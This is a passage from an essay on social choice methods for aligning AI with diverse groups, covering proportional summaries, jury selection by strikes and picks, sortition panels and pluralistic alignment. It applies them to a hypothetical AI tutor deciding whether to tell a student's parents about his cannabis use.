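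In a practical test, the method summarised 100 Americans' views on abortion in five statements, which the researchers then showed to 100 other people. Eighty-four of them said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented.

A small community gains little from this, because a group of 2 percent earns a statement only if the list has at least 50. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, instead divide the length of the whole text in proportion to support. If nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite, the majority's view gets nine tenths of the words, since equal space would suggest an even split. By that standard, the religious community would get two words in a 100-word summary. Boehmer and colleagues also show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model makes more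 mistakes, but those mistakes are likely to be worst for the people the model knows least about. A panel's report to the company should therefore include dissents that members write themselves, however few members dissent.

### Juries in proportion

Two economics papers from 2026 study how opposing sides could choose a jury that reflects the pool it comes from. In *Selecting Proportional Juries*, Takatsuji (2026) imagines a pool of 70 blue and 30 red people and a jury of ten. One side wants blue jurors and the other wants red ones. If each side may strike 45 people, the blue side can remove all 30 reds. If each side instead picks five jurors, the red side can fill half the jury with reds, who make up only 30% of the pool.

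Combining strikes and picks solves the problem. Suppose there are five rounds, and in each round both sides strike nine people and then pick one. The blue side strikes reds and picks blues, while the red side does the opposite. The red side picks a red juror in each of the first three rounds, after which no reds are left, so the other seven jurors are blue. The jury therefore has the same proportions as the pool. Takatsuji proves that either side can secure at least its fair share, rounded down, if picks and strikes stay close enough to the right ratio throughout.

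Cohen and colleagues propose a simpler procedure. One side divides the pool into one group for each seat, and the other picks one person from each group. To choose a single juror from nine people, one side would name its five favourites and the other would take the one it likes best of those five. That person is exactly in the middle of the nine.

For the tutor, a parents' association and a students' union could choose a panel this way from a large random pool, which would make it hard for either to call the panel biased. But they would need to know a lot about each person's opinions. The method also works with only two sides, as Takatsuji reports impossibility results for more than two, and a 2 percent community wouldn't be one of them. Even if it were, its fair share of ten seats, with two people in a pool of 100, would be 0.2 seats, which rounds down to zero.

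*Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) proposes a stricter standard that does not depend on opposing sides. Every subset of the population, including those nobody has named, should be able to claim its share of the seats. A community that makes up 2% of the population would then get two seats on a panel of 100, if the organisers measure similarity using traits that distinguish the community. Those two members can still lose every vote, because a proportional method gives a small group only a small share of the seats.

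### Answers that don't pick a winner

Sometimes the AI doesn't need a verdict, because it can give different people different answers or give everyone several. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes three forms of this "pluralistic alignment". In Overton pluralism, the model presents all the reasonable views on a subject. In steerable pluralism, it adopts a perspective to suit the user or the situation. In distributional pluralism, its answers roughly match the spread of opinion in a population.

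Suppose the boy asks the tutor whether he ought to tell his parents himself. The tutor could explain why many people would say yes and why others would wait, and add that the consequences could be severe in some families. Students who need to know about the community's experience would then hear about it without the community having to win a vote. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that developers can train models to answer like this. But somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and most people may not consider a small community's beliefs reasonable. A panel could help by judging whether a view deserves a hearing, which is a lower standard than agreeing with it.

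Presenting each view as often as the public holds it works less well. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) describes this method as unsuitable for apps that advise people how to vote, because these should always show a range of views. If the tutor used it, the community's warning would appear in one out of fifty conversations, and the boy who needed it would probably not see it.

Letting each family choose a setting would be a form of steerable pluralism. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that personalising an AI risks reinforcing what users already believe, and notes calls to limit it. A more basic problem for the tutor is that the parents would probably control the setting, and so would settle the dispute with their son in their own favour.

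A mixture of views doesn't help the tutor decide, because it must either send the message or not. The choice also affects other families. The boy said he had been using cannabis with friends. If his parents have chosen to hear everything, they will probably find out about the friends too, and may ring the other parents. If one of the friends belongs to the religious community, his own family's setting would not protect him.

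A single rule can still make an exception for people in his position. Before contacting anyone, the tutor could ask the student whether it is safe for his parents to know, leave out anything that identifies his friends, and turn to a school counsellor if he says his parents might throw him out. Some students would lie to avoid trouble, so the panel would have to decide how far to believe them. The community's two members would only need to convince enough of the other 98 that the exception is worth having, and many parents outside the community might want it for their own children.
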